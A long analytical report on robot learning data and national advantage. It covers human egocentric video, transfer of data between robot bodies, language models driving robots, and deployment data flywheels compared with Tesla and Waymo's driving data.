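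Human video appears to help less with finger movements, even when force doesn't matter. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo et al., 2026) kept about 350 hours of robot data fixed and increased the human video from about 18 to 1,850 hours. On real-robot recordings, the error in predicting where the wrist would move fell by about 20 percent, but errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect that errors in estimating hand poses from video are too large relative to these small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

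The NVIDIA team got better results from finger data than Yuan and colleagues did, perhaps because it used more video and described the hand differently. Yuan and colleagues recorded the positions of the fingertips. When the NVIDIA team compared that method with converting finger movements into robot joint angles, the joint angles worked more reliably. Removing the fingers from the training data gave poor results on all the tasks.

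Video also teaches a model less about objects than about hands. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained video models on between 300 and 30,000 hours of footage and asked them to predict what would happen when a person moved in a given way. They scored the overlap between predicted and real outlines separately for hands and objects. The best model predicted the position of the hands almost exactly, but it got the shape of the sheet of paper they were folding wrong throughout.

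The scores for hands and objects both rose with more footage, but the score for objects rose more slowly and levelled off far lower. A model with 1,000 hours of footage and the person's skeleton drawn onto each frame produced more accurate hands than a model with 30,000 hours and no skeleton. For objects, only a new training method that gave more weight to their movement raised the limit, and it closed only part of the gap with hands. A country could not close the rest just by filming ten times as many hours.

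Robots can still do precise work with enough robot data for the task. Jin and colleagues' robot assembled gears in 15 of 20 attempts and inserted flowers in 11 of 20. These tasks had the most teleoperation data, with nine hours for the gears and seven for the flowers. Some projects, such as Being-H0.8, have begun to pretrain on touch as well as egocentric video, but people must wear sensors to record touch, which makes each hour of data harder to collect.

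### Who can film the most varied work?

The company Build AI has released one of the largest public collections of factory footage, Egocentric-100K. According to Ma and colleagues, it contains 100,405 hours of video from 14,228 workers wearing head-mounted glasses, or about seven hours each, roughly one shift. Dong and colleagues used footage from the data firm Mecka, whose 14,019 participants contributed about two hours each. Collectors need many people for a short time each, so a large population matters less than the money to pay them and permission to film.

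Companies can film people in many countries, as micro1 does. Ego4D, an older research collection, has footage from 931 people in nine countries. For Egocentric-100K, Ma and colleagues list the workers' industries but not their countries. Whoever pays for the recordings can train on them, unless a government stops the footage from leaving the country.

At the $3 an hour that Gao Bo earns in Shandong, 100,000 hours of video would cost about $300,000 in wages. Filtering raises the cost of each usable hour. *Open-HumanWAM* kept about half of its 104,000 hours, and Yuan and colleagues kept about a tenth of their 18,000, so a usable hour would cost between $6 and $30 in Shandong wages. A $46,000 humanoid that records 750 hours a year for three years costs about $20 an hour, before the trainer's wages and rent. Video is cheaper if developers keep most of it, but the difference could disappear if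 they discard nine hours in ten.

Developers don't have to pay to record some of the best footage, because it is already online. More than four-fifths of the 50,000 hours of video in *Open-HumanWAM* came from the internet, and the group, led from Peking University, has released the whole collection along with its code and models. Robots now have a common supply of pretraining data that developers in every country can download. An's argument is based on the assumption that robots lack such a supply.

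Nationality still matters for work that outsiders cannot easily film. Egocentric-100K shows thousands of workers, but all of them do factory work, so it lacks the variety of homes, shops and farms that helps most. China has an unusually wide range of manual work and local governments willing to give companies access to it, as JD.com's agreement with Suqian shows. But some factory owners in Guangdong refuse to allow filming, and firms anywhere that make chips or aircraft engines have good reason to keep their methods private. A country might hold a lasting lead in footage of a few trades that restrict filming, but probably not in footage of ordinary work.

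A company that buys footage of people must also be able to train on it. *EgoScale* used 256 NVIDIA GB200 processors for pretraining alone. Training on video, like simulation, therefore takes a lot of computing power, which puts companies in smaller countries at a disadvantage.

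## Does data from one robot help a different robot?

Data from one robot helps another, mainly with new tasks, new instructions and unfamiliar scenes. It helps less when the work needs precise contact. The value of a national total of robot hours depends on how well the data transfers. If data taught only the kind of robot that recorded it, China's total would be many smaller collections. But good transfer does not clearly favour either side, because it lets a country with few robots learn from other countries' data and a country with many kinds of robot pool all its data.

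### What changes with the body

A model trained by imitation learns to turn camera images into motor commands, and a different robot body changes both the images and the commands. Unitree's G1 humanoid has 29 joints and a Franka arm, common in laboratories, has seven, so joint angles recorded on one don't correspond to the joints of the other. A two-fingered gripper can only pinch, while a hand with several fingers can also wrap around a bottle or turn it.

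Different robots have cameras in different places, so their cameras show different things. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in which a single arm failed to put a flower in a vase because its only close-up camera, on the wrist, could not see the vase's mouth. A two-armed robot succeeded by moving its free arm until that arm's camera could see the mouth. People who teleoperate robots usually watch the scene directly and rarely move a camera to get a better view, so their recordings contain few examples of this for a model to copy.

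Robots also take commands at different rates. If one robot records a movement at 10 commands a second and another replays it at 50, the second moves five times too fast. *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints directly takes about 83 commands a second, whereas an arm bolted to a table can wait between movements without falling over.

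### How one model can drive many bodies

The simplest fix is to record where the hand should go instead of how the joints should bend. Let T be the hand's target position and orientation, and let f_r(q) be the place where robot r's hand ends up when its joints are at angles q. Each robot's own software then solves

f_r(q) = T

for q. The same T works for any arm that can reach it. It also suits language models, which handle positions in space better than joint angles. On a simulated two-arm benchmark, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 15.6 percent of the time with hand positions and 9.7 percent with joint angles. But a shared hand position says nothing about how to close two very different hands around an object.

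Another method keeps each robot's own commands in one long list, as Levine's company does. Instead of only filling the unused entries with zeros, a developer can mask them, so that training ignores them:

error = Σ mᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σ mᵢ

Here aᵢ is the demonstrator's value for entry i, âᵢ is the model's, and mᵢ is 1 if the robot has that joint and 0 if it doesn't. In a list of 32 entries, the error would include seven for a seven-joint arm and 29 for a G1. The model learns more from the mixture if each entry represents the same joint, such as the left elbow, on every robot.

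Some developers give each type of robot its own small input and output layers and share one large network across all the robots. The input layers convert a robot's joint readings into a common internal format, and the output layers convert the network's output into commands for that robot. NVIDIA built its GR00T models this way. To add a robot, a developer can start by training only the new layers, which takes far less data than training the shared network.

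### Sixty datasets, mostly from four robots

Open X-Embodiment, released in 2023, was the first large attempt to pool data across robots. It combined more than 60 datasets that different laboratories had recorded on their own robots. In tests at several of those laboratories, models trained on data from many types of robot performed better than models trained only on data from the robot being tested.

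*OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that four robots supply over 85 percent of the collection's real recordings, and that most of its datasets show one robot in one fixed place. A model can therefore learn to associate a task with the colour of an arm or the look of a room. Models trained on the collection usually need further training on a new robot, even one that closely resembles a robot in the data.

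Ji's team, at the University of California, Berkeley, includes Ken Goldberg, who estimated the 100,000-year data gap. They edited the recordings to show other robots:

1. Software finds the robot's outline in each frame, erases it and fills in the background.
2. A simulator moves a different robot's hand along the same path, shifting the robot's base until the arm can reach every point.
3. The software pastes the simulated robot into the frame.

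The hand's path doesn't change, so the original action labels still apply. The team edited 16 of the datasets to show up to nine robots each and produced over 4.4 million trajectories, more than three times the number in the original collection. Their system can edit 75 short clips a minute, so a million would take about nine days.

In simulation, the researchers trained models on recordings edited to show several different robots, then tested them on a robot they had left out. These models often did about as well as models trained on recordings edited to show the test robot. The team then trained models on recordings of a small WidowX arm and tested them on a real Franka arm, with ten attempts at each of four tasks for each gripper. Adding edited images to the training improved success by 24 percent for OpenVLA and by 45 percent for π0. With a gripper that was not in the edited data, the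 two models succeeded 75 and 82 percent of the time.

The real test is weaker evidence of transfer than the simulated one, because the Franka arm was one of the nine edited robots and only the gripper was new. The method also assumes that every robot can do the task in the same way with a similar gripper, and the team tested it mainly on pick-and-place tasks. For these tasks, software can create much of the variety of robot bodies that a country might otherwise get by owning many types of robot.

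### What other robots' data adds

The largest controlled comparison is *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, a Toyota Research Institute paper by Lin, Arora and colleagues, presented at a 2026 robotics conference. They started with 523 hours of recordings from their own robot and added other kinds of data, for a total of about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings. They trained 89 models on different mixtures and compared them in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real trials on a robot with two Franka arms.

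Some models trained on all the data at once, while others trained first on the added data and then on data from the team's own robot.

| Added data | Effect on new tasks, changed scenes or instructions |
|---|---|
| 1,150 hours from 12 other robot setups | Clear gains, largest when used only in the first phase |
| General images with text | Among the largest gains; helped in both phases |
| Written descriptions of the robot recordings | Clear gains, in the first phase only |
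| Written descriptions of human video | Among the largest gains; helped in both phases |
| Codes for movement in video (latent actions) | Gains only when the target robot had little data |
| Compressed robot commands | No significant gain; one version did worse on new tasks |

None of these significantly changed success on tasks the robot had already practised. However, the gains added up. A model trained on all the useful kinds of data succeeded 72.6 percent of the time on eight new simulated tasks, a 36.4 percent improvement on a model trained only on the team's own robot. After 200 demonstrations per task, it averaged 90.2 percent completion on three long real-world jobs, such as packing a string bag.

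The robot data in Ma and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect, lowering prediction error much more on practised tasks than on new ones. Ma's team had 1,500 demonstrations from their target robot, so pretraining could add a lot on familiar tasks, while the Toyota team had 53,411. Data from other robots probably improves a robot's basic skill when it has little data of its own, and that benefit shrinks as it gets more.

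The Toyota results weaken the claim that a stock of robot data gives a country an advantage. Two of the most useful additions to the training data were images with text and descriptions of human video, which are much easier to gather than robot recordings. The data from other robots was also public, a cleaned-up selection from Open X-Embodiment.

### A new robot with no demonstrations

In October 2026, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested GPT-6 Astra on eight real robot setups, from single arms to a G1 humanoid. The model received no demonstrations and no training on these robots, only written information such as joint limits, camera positions and safety rules, and in some cases advice on where to grip.

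| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching, on a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Plugging in a connector, on three robots | 0 of 11 |

The adaptation data for each robot was therefore a few pages of text, though sometimes an expert had to write it. On a robot with many-fingered hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object. After a person wrote out grasping movements, it succeeded three times out of three. On a wheeled two-armed robot, Astra wrote its own guide after reading the manufacturer's documents and testing the sensors.

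This is only partial evidence that data transfers between robots, because it is unclear what data Astra was trained on. If its skill comes mostly from text, code and images, the result shows that a robot can do simple work with little robot data from any source. If OpenAI trained it on recordings of other robots, the result is strong evidence of transfer.

### Language models driving a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated G1 on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then ran in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

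GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Most failures were in gripping and placing objects rather than in working out what to do.

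A simulated test shows, under the same conditions for every model, whether a model can understand a scene, plan, and turn its plan into commands for an unfamiliar body. It is a poor guide to cost, speed and damage. Many simulators pause while the model thinks. On one such benchmark, GPT-6 Astra averaged 55 minutes of computing on tasks whose standard limits allow only 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement. On a real G1, it spent about 90 percent of each run thinking, and one handling task took over an hour. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running, it correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg, but too late to keep the egg from charring.

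Mistakes in a simulator also have no physical consequences. On one real arm, two of three attempts to insert a plug ended with a collision fault that Astra could not clear, and a robot hand overheated during repeated grasp attempts.

Success rates in real-world tests are lower but have risen quickly. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, running each task 30 times. The model succeeded in 41.2 percent of trials, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Artificial Analysis used different tasks, so the gap between 61 and 41 percent does not measure the difference between simulation and reality.

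Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a company that evaluates robot models ranks two language models above every model built specifically for robots. But language models are still slow and expensive for robot tasks. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model completes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing.

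Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their language models specifically for robots. Language models usually control robots by writing code, and until October their robot scores closely followed their coding scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot score is 382 points higher than its coding ability predicts, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of beating a rival by ten. Playground's public results cannot establish the cause. If the company is right, robot data contributed to the recent gains, but the number of types of robot it came from is unknown.

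### Where robot training still matters

When a language model controls a robot, much of its success comes from the lower-level software that handles movement. Berman and colleagues tested models older than the autumn 2026 ones and found that none could make a humanoid stand up from the floor by controlling it directly. The models could steer a four-legged robot through simple environments when a pretrained controller handled the legs. Each new body therefore needs its own controller for balance and movement, but developers can train one in simulation, as they routinely do for walking.

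Training on robot data matters more for difficult handling tasks. In simulated tests for *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Chinese robot maker Galbot ran GPT-6 Astra alone and also had it check and correct the movements that π0.5 proposed.

| Simulated tasks | GPT-6 Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm, mostly picking and placing (success) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
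| Two arms, including folding and building (success) | 26% | About 16% | 48% |
| Many-fingered hands (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

Astra did best alone on the simple tasks, where π0.5 had no training on the benchmark. For the harder two-arm tasks, Galbot used a version of π0.5 that had trained on them, and this version supplied 86 percent of the movements when it worked with Astra. For the many-fingered hands, π0.5 had trained on 1,000 demonstrations, 100 for each task. At An's rate, one worker could record those in little more than a week. Robot data was clearly valuable here, but the amount was small.

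### Who gains from better transfer

A simple formula shows why transfer can favour either side. Let τ be the value of an hour from another type of robot, compared with an hour from the robot in question:

useful hours = own hours + τ × accessible hours from other robots

Suppose a leading country has 100,000 hours of data from each of ten types of robot, and its rival has 100,000 hours from an eleventh type. If both double their data every six months, the lag formula from the scaling discussion gives the rival's delay in reaching the leader's level for a single type of robot.

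| Value of another robot's hour (τ) | Leader keeps all its data | Half the leader's data is public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No lag | No lag |
| 0.3 | 11 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 20 months | 4 months |

If data doesn't transfer between robots, the leader's million hours are ten separate collections, and it is level with its rival on any one robot. Better transfer widens the leader's advantage if it can keep its data private. If half of that data is public, the rival gets most of the benefit. If all of it is public, the rival is slightly ahead because it also has its own private hours. So when transfer is good, access to data matters more than ownership of robots.

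For China, this means pooling recordings from its many robot makers could be worth far more than any one maker's data. Better transfer would also remove part of the technical obstacle to passing datasets between companies, but it would not make them more willing to share. Many centres may also add little variety in robot bodies. The largest, in Shijingshan, was built around one manufacturer's humanoid.

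Good transfer between robots helps the United States and smaller countries by weakening the advantage China gets from making most of the world's humanoids. American developers, who can no longer import new Chinese humanoids, could train a model on recordings from laboratory arms and people, then adapt it to whatever robot they can buy. The formula leaves out language models, which provide the benefits of τ in a different way. If general-purpose models keep getting better at controlling robots from written instructions, the country with the best ones would gain more than the country with the most robots, at least for simple handling.

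To separate the two possibilities, researchers could train models on increasing amounts of data from other robots, from about 1,000 hours to a million, and test each model on a robot absent from training. If success levelled off near the amount of data that anyone can download, a large private collection would add little and the latecomer would benefit. If success kept rising, the large collector would benefit. The tests would need to include plugging in connectors and handling cloth, because success at simple pick-and-place would probably level off with less data.

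A second comparison would keep the hours of data fixed and vary the number of robot types. If more types helped, the researchers could test whether images edited to show other robots work as well as data from real ones. A country with many kinds of robot would have an advantage only if the edited images did worse.

The closest existing result favours latecomers. In Ma and colleagues' study, 5,000 hours of robot data helped hardly more on new tasks than 100 hours did. But error on new tasks might still fall with more hours if the recordings were more varied.

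## Do robots already at work build a lead that feeds itself?

Robots improve by practising the job they are deployed to do, and a few hundred attempts can make them noticeably faster and more reliable. It is much less certain that the improvement wins enough new orders to keep a leader's advantage growing. No robot maker has shown this, and self-driving cars, the longest test so far, give it little support. Tesla had by far the most miles, but Waymo carried passengers without a driver more than five years before Tesla did.

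### The loop and its condition

A data flywheel has five steps:

1. A company places robots with paying customers.
2. The robots record their work, including failures and the corrections people make.
3. The company retrains its model on the recordings.
4. The new model makes fewer mistakes or works faster.
5. More customers order robots, and the larger fleet records more.

The recordings cost little because the customer is paying for the work anyway. But the loop speeds up only if step 5 is strong enough to offset the diminishing returns in step 4. Suppose a robot's failure rate falls as a power law in the amount of data D, with the exponent β used for scaling laws. The number of tasks it completes between failures then grows as D^β. Suppose also that a robot that goes 1 percent longer between failures wins η percent more orders. The data that the fleet adds each year is then

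new data per year = k × D^(β × η)

where k is a constant. The loop compounds at an accelerating rate only if β × η is greater than 1. With β = 0.3, close to the figure fitted to Xiaomi's results, doubling the data lets a robot go 23 percent longer between failures. Orders would have to double in response, which requires η to be about 3.3.

The same product determines whether a rival catches up. In the table, the leader starts with four times as much data as the rival, and the rival at first collects data fast enough to double its stock in a year.

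| β × η | Leader's data compared with the rival's after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 1.2 | 6 times | About 100 times |

Below 1, the smaller stock grows faster in percentage terms and the gap closes. Above 1, the leader pulls further ahead until it runs out of customers.

Nobody has measured η for robots, and it is unlikely to be constant. A factory has no use for a robot that drops one part in five, may buy dozens once the robot drops only one in a thousand, and gains little from a further improvement to one in ten thousand. Orders therefore respond strongly to quality only around the point where the robot starts to pay for itself. A lead could feed itself quickly in that range but barely at all outside it.

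### When a latecomer wins

Economists have studied the same loop in consumer software. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that compete on price in every period. A customer values firm i's product at

value = s_i + f_i(N_i)

where s_i is what the product is worth before any learning and f_i(N_i) is the value added by learning from N_i earlier periods of sales, up to a ceiling. If the firms differ only in how much they have sold, the one that wins a period improves its product and wins every later period too.

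An entrant with less data can still win if its robot can eventually become better than the leader's. Suppose the leader's robot is worth 15 a year to a customer and can't improve. A newcomer's robot is worth 10 at first, but its better design lets it reach 18. If everyone values a benefit next year at 90 percent of the same benefit this year, the leader's robot is worth 150 over all future years. The newcomer's is worth about 168 if it improves steadily and reaches 18 after two years. In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, the firm that offers more value over time wins, so the newcomer takes the market by selling cheaply at first. It would still win if reaching 18 took eight years, but not if it took nine.

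Venture capital or a government could supply the money the newcomer needs to survive those early years. In the model, one firm wins every customer in each period, but real factories often keep a second supplier. That would leave the loser with some data and make catching up easier.

The model implies that if a government forces firms to share what they learn from customers, each firm has less reason to offer early customers a low price, because its rivals benefit too. China's plans to pool robot data could therefore spread data through the country but slow the deployment that produces it.

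In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright explain that an advantage from data lasts when the data keeps adding value at high volumes, stays relevant and is hard to replace, and when rivals cannot copy the improvements it produces. The data also has to help customers other than the one who supplied it. A smart thermostat does not meet this last condition because it mostly learns one household's habits. A robot that has learned the layout of one factory has the same problem. Its owner will be reluctant to replace it, but the next factory gains little.

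Studies of other industries have found that more data helps, within limits. Schaefer and colleagues, cited by Hagiu and Wright, found that search results improve with more data on previous searches. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, at a diminishing rate, but that adding more products to a category made almost no difference. If robots behave similarly, data from a parcel-sorting fleet would improve its parcel sorting but do little for other tasks, such as laundry.

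### Practising on the job

Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed measurement of steps 2 to 4. The team trained a two-armed robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes for a factory. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, and the team added demonstrations of each task. The robot then practised, and a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator took over to correct a mistake.

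A second network learned to estimate from the camera images how many steps remained until the task was done. The team used it to score each action:

advantage = (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after) − (steps taken)

If the robot has 100 steps left and takes ten, it should have 90 left. If it has only 80 left, the advantage is +10. The team labelled actions "positive" or "negative" by these scores and counted every human correction as positive. The controller trained on both kinds, so it learned from failures as well as successes. At work, it received the "positive" label as an instruction.

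| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | 50% more items per hour |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

Practice more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failures when making espresso and handling a wide mix of laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

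These gains needed surprisingly little data. Even if every box attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed, the two rounds would take 320 robot-hours in total, or ten eight-hour days for four robots. A competitor with a similar starting model could do the same practice in two weeks. Returns also diminished quickly on the easy task, folding T-shirts. Success passed 90 percent after the first round, and the second mainly made the robot faster. But output on boxes fell after the first round and rose only after the second.

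People still had to judge the attempts, correct the robot and reset the scene. If that labour grows with the fleet, step 2 becomes more expensive when the flywheel should be making it cheaper. Amin and colleagues did not test step 5, since they measured how the robots improved, not how many more a customer would then buy.

### Sorting parcels in Hangzhou

Robotera, a Chinese robot maker, has the clearest commercial example. In November 2026 it had 45 of its M7 robots at China Post's mail centre in Hangzhou, according to Gasgoo's *45 Robotera M7 Embodied Robots Start Work at China Post in Hangzhou* (2026). The M7 has a humanlike upper body on a fixed base. It picks up small parcels, identifies them, turns them the right way and places them on the feeder of an automatic sorter.

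Xi Yue, a co-founder, told Yicai Global that robots have to reach about 70 out of 100 before customers will let several of them work in a real setting, and that this work then raises them to 90 or more. The data needed to reach 70 therefore can't come from that work and has to be staged at training grounds, a role that critics of the grounds tend to overlook. Staged recordings matter less once a robot is past 70.

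The robots got much faster. Łysoń (2026), in *45 humanoidalnych robotów dostało pracę na poczcie*, reports that they handled 500 to 600 items an hour in the first tests in April. Gasgoo reports 1,200 in early September and more than 1,500 by late November. Output roughly doubled in the first five months and rose by about a quarter in the next two and a half, which is consistent with diminishing returns. These rates are probably per robot, since 1,500 items shared among 45 robots would be an implausibly low 33 an hour each.

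Łysoń points out that nobody has published how the company measured the rates, how many robots took part, what a full shift produces or how often workers have to step in. Robotera claims an operational success rate above 90 percent without defining it. If it means that one parcel in ten goes wrong, a robot handling 1,500 an hour would leave 150 for people to fix. The speed-up could come from better software or grippers as well as from data.

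Xi expects the next robots in similar settings to improve in weeks instead of months. That would help Robotera expand, but it would also help a latecomer that started with equally good data. Robotera already works at 11 postal sites in eight cities in Guangdong and began a partnership with the German logistics group DHL in November, so its robots may soon learn outside China. The size of its fleet is uncertain because Gasgoo puts total deliveries to logistics companies in the hundreds, while Robotera cites "thousand-unit deliveries" that began in the second quarter in its funding announcement.

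The job limits what the robots can learn. They remove irregular parcels that could disrupt the sorter, so they handle each of the oddest objects only once, even though those objects would be the most useful for training a model to grip.

### A humanoid at Mercedes-Benz

In November 2026, Google DeepMind tested a humanoid, Apollo 2 from the American company Apptronik, on working car production lines. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in a container in the order the line needed them. One model moved its arms and hands, and a second kept track of the job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the first as DeepMind's most capable model of its kind. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the tests took place in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, with a 96 percent success rate.

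This is impressive for a general-purpose model on a real line, though it may not yet be good enough to be profitable. If 96 percent is the rate per bracket, a container of ten would be complete and correct only about two-thirds of the time. DeepMind has not disclosed the number of attempts, the length of the trial or whether the robot kept pace with the line.

The trial is better evidence for broad pretraining than for a data flywheel. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (科创板日报, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model improved greatly after a few weeks of post-training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line. A company that can reach 96 percent in weeks does not need years of recordings from car factories to enter the market. The trial also shows that the developers who learn from a robot's work can be in a different country from the robot. The brackets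 were in Hungary and Germany, but the developers of both the robot and the model are American.

### Mostly routine

Companies publish how many humanoids they ship, but there is no reliable count of how many do useful paid work. Zhu Kai, who runs the Shijingshan training centre, estimates that fewer than 1,150 of the humanoids China shipped in the first half of 2026 can do practical production tasks. Some of these are probably in unpaid trials. The Chinese government wants capacity to deploy about 10,000 robots by the end of the year, but its programme also covers training and testing. A few thousand humanoids in regular industrial work worldwide is a plausible figure for late 2026, but only a guess.

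Even a small fleet of working robots could record more hours of data than China's training grounds. A thousand robots working 2,000 hours a year would record two million hours, about what 70 centres the size of Cixi's could produce. Robots at work don't need a person to steer them, so they can record for more than the three hours a day that teleoperation typically achieves.

Almost all of those hours would show the same few movements. Humanoids are entering factories "one station and one repetitive task at a time", according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). One robot taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker. Robots from Aitu, a sewing technology company, separate pieces of fabric with 97 percent success, but that figure covers only one type of product and fabric. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general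 manager, expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving robots on individual processes before they start coordinating several tasks.

The largest fleets of AI-guided robots outside car parks and roads also collect data on a narrow range of tasks. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 boxes a week. Stretch is a wheeled base with one arm, not a humanoid, and its data is excellent evidence about unloading trailers but contains very little about tasks such as opening a jar.

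A robot's recordings also become less informative as it makes fewer mistakes. In one trial at a Chinese electronics manufacturer, a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to Xinhua, so the shift produced no failures to learn from. Collecting 100 failures takes about 1,000 attempts if the robot fails one time in ten, and 100,000 if it fails one time in a thousand. This favours large fleets, because only they encounter rare failures often. It is probably the best argument that a lead in deployed robots could last, but it applies only to jobs where rare failures matter to the buyer.

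### Tesla's miles and Waymo's

Driving is one such job. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, which might reach 90 percent accuracy with moderate use but need far more use to reach 99 percent, let alone 99.99. Most of the economic value comes from the last gains in accuracy, because a car that can handle everything except dust storms still needs a driver. Driving is therefore where fleet data should be most likely to give a lasting lead.

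Tesla bet early that data from the cars it sold would help it build better ones. Those cars have cameras and, in recent years, software that steers while the driver supervises. In 2016 Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in *Master Plan, Part Deux* that worldwide regulatory approval for self-driving would take about six billion miles of driving. Tesla's customers passed six billion supervised miles in the autumn of 2025, when the company's taxi service in Austin still had an employee in each car to monitor it. In January 2026 Tesla began removing the monitors, and Musk put the requirement at roughly ten billion miles.

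Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By the end of September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about a fiftieth of the miles Tesla's cars had driven under human supervision.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles reported by autumn 2025 | Over 6 billion, with a person supervising | 127 million, with nobody at the wheel |
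| Main sensors | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers |
| Public rides with no employee in the car | From January 2026 | From October 2020 |

Tesla, which had the most data, therefore did not lead, at least up to the start of 2026. It can build cars far faster than Waymo, and its service could still overtake Waymo's. If it does, fleet data will be part of the reason, but it will have taken Tesla about a decade and fifty times Waymo's miles.

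Miles driven are a poor measure of training data. A car cannot upload everything its cameras see, and most of the footage would show an empty motorway. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a conference in 2021 that engineers had written 221 triggers, rules that made a car save a clip when something unusual happened, such as its radar and camera readings not matching. Tesla trained its vision system on a million ten-second clips, about 2,800 hours of video, from a fleet that was driving millions of miles a day. The fleet was valuable because it found rare events, and a large robot fleet would be valuable for much the same reason.

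Waymo collected data from fewer miles than Tesla but recorded more about each one. Its lidar measures the distance to objects directly, while Tesla's software has to work it out from images. Waymo also mapped its cities in detail and limited its service to them, which reduced the number of rare cases its cars had to handle. Tesla wanted one system that could drive anywhere, which is a harder problem.

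Waymo researchers trained models on about 500,000 hours of driving to predict how other road users will move and to plan the car's own path (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). Performance improved with computing power, following a power law, and the improvement carried over to simulated driving, in which the model's decisions change what happens next. The best use of a larger computing budget was to increase the model's size 1.5 times as fast as the data. These results support scaling, but they also mean that a company with more miles needs even more computing power to benefit from them.

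Waymo used simulation to multiply its smaller supply of driving data. In 2021 the company reported over 20 million miles on public roads and over 20 billion in simulation. Engineers can replay a near miss with a cyclist, making the cyclist a little faster or the road wet, and turn one rare event into hundreds of examples. A rival therefore doesn't have to wait for its fleet to encounter every variation.

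Chinese operators reached a similar scale without either company's data. In October 2025, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, about as many as the paid rides Waymo gave each week that spring. Baidu runs most of its service in Chinese cities, where Waymo doesn't operate. Permits, maps and local traffic divide the market by country, so an American lead in miles did little to stop a Chinese company from building its own.

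Money and public trust also affected which companies led. Cruise, one of Hagiu and Wright's examples of a company learning from its fleet, had several million miles of data but lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the following year.

### From roads to hands

Driving data is easier to collect than handling data. Every ordinary driver produces correct examples, and the data includes their steering and braking commands. Film of people at work has no equivalent commands. Tesla's customers also paid for the equipment that collects the data. Driving takes only a few controls, while a version of Robotera's M7 has 42 independently moving joints. A robot hand also has to touch things with the right force, whereas a car mainly has to avoid touching them. Xinhua reports the same division within robotics,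 where walking and route planning are maturing faster than grasping and assembly.

Roads are also more alike than jobs are. A car that learns to handle a roundabout in one town can use the skill in the next, so each mile helps the whole fleet. Robots that handle objects are likely to produce many small self-reinforcing leads, each limited to one task and perhaps one company, because a robot that feeds parcels into a sorter learns little about sewing. A country would need many of these leads to hold a national advantage.

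Factory robots' mistakes, however, do much less harm. A dropped bracket delays a production line for seconds, so a factory can put a robot to work long before it is as reliable as a driverless car has to be. Robot makers can therefore start using data from working robots to improve them sooner than Waymo or Tesla could with cars, and with fewer machines. Their rivals can do the same, since they need to reach only 70 out of 100 to get a first robot onto a line.

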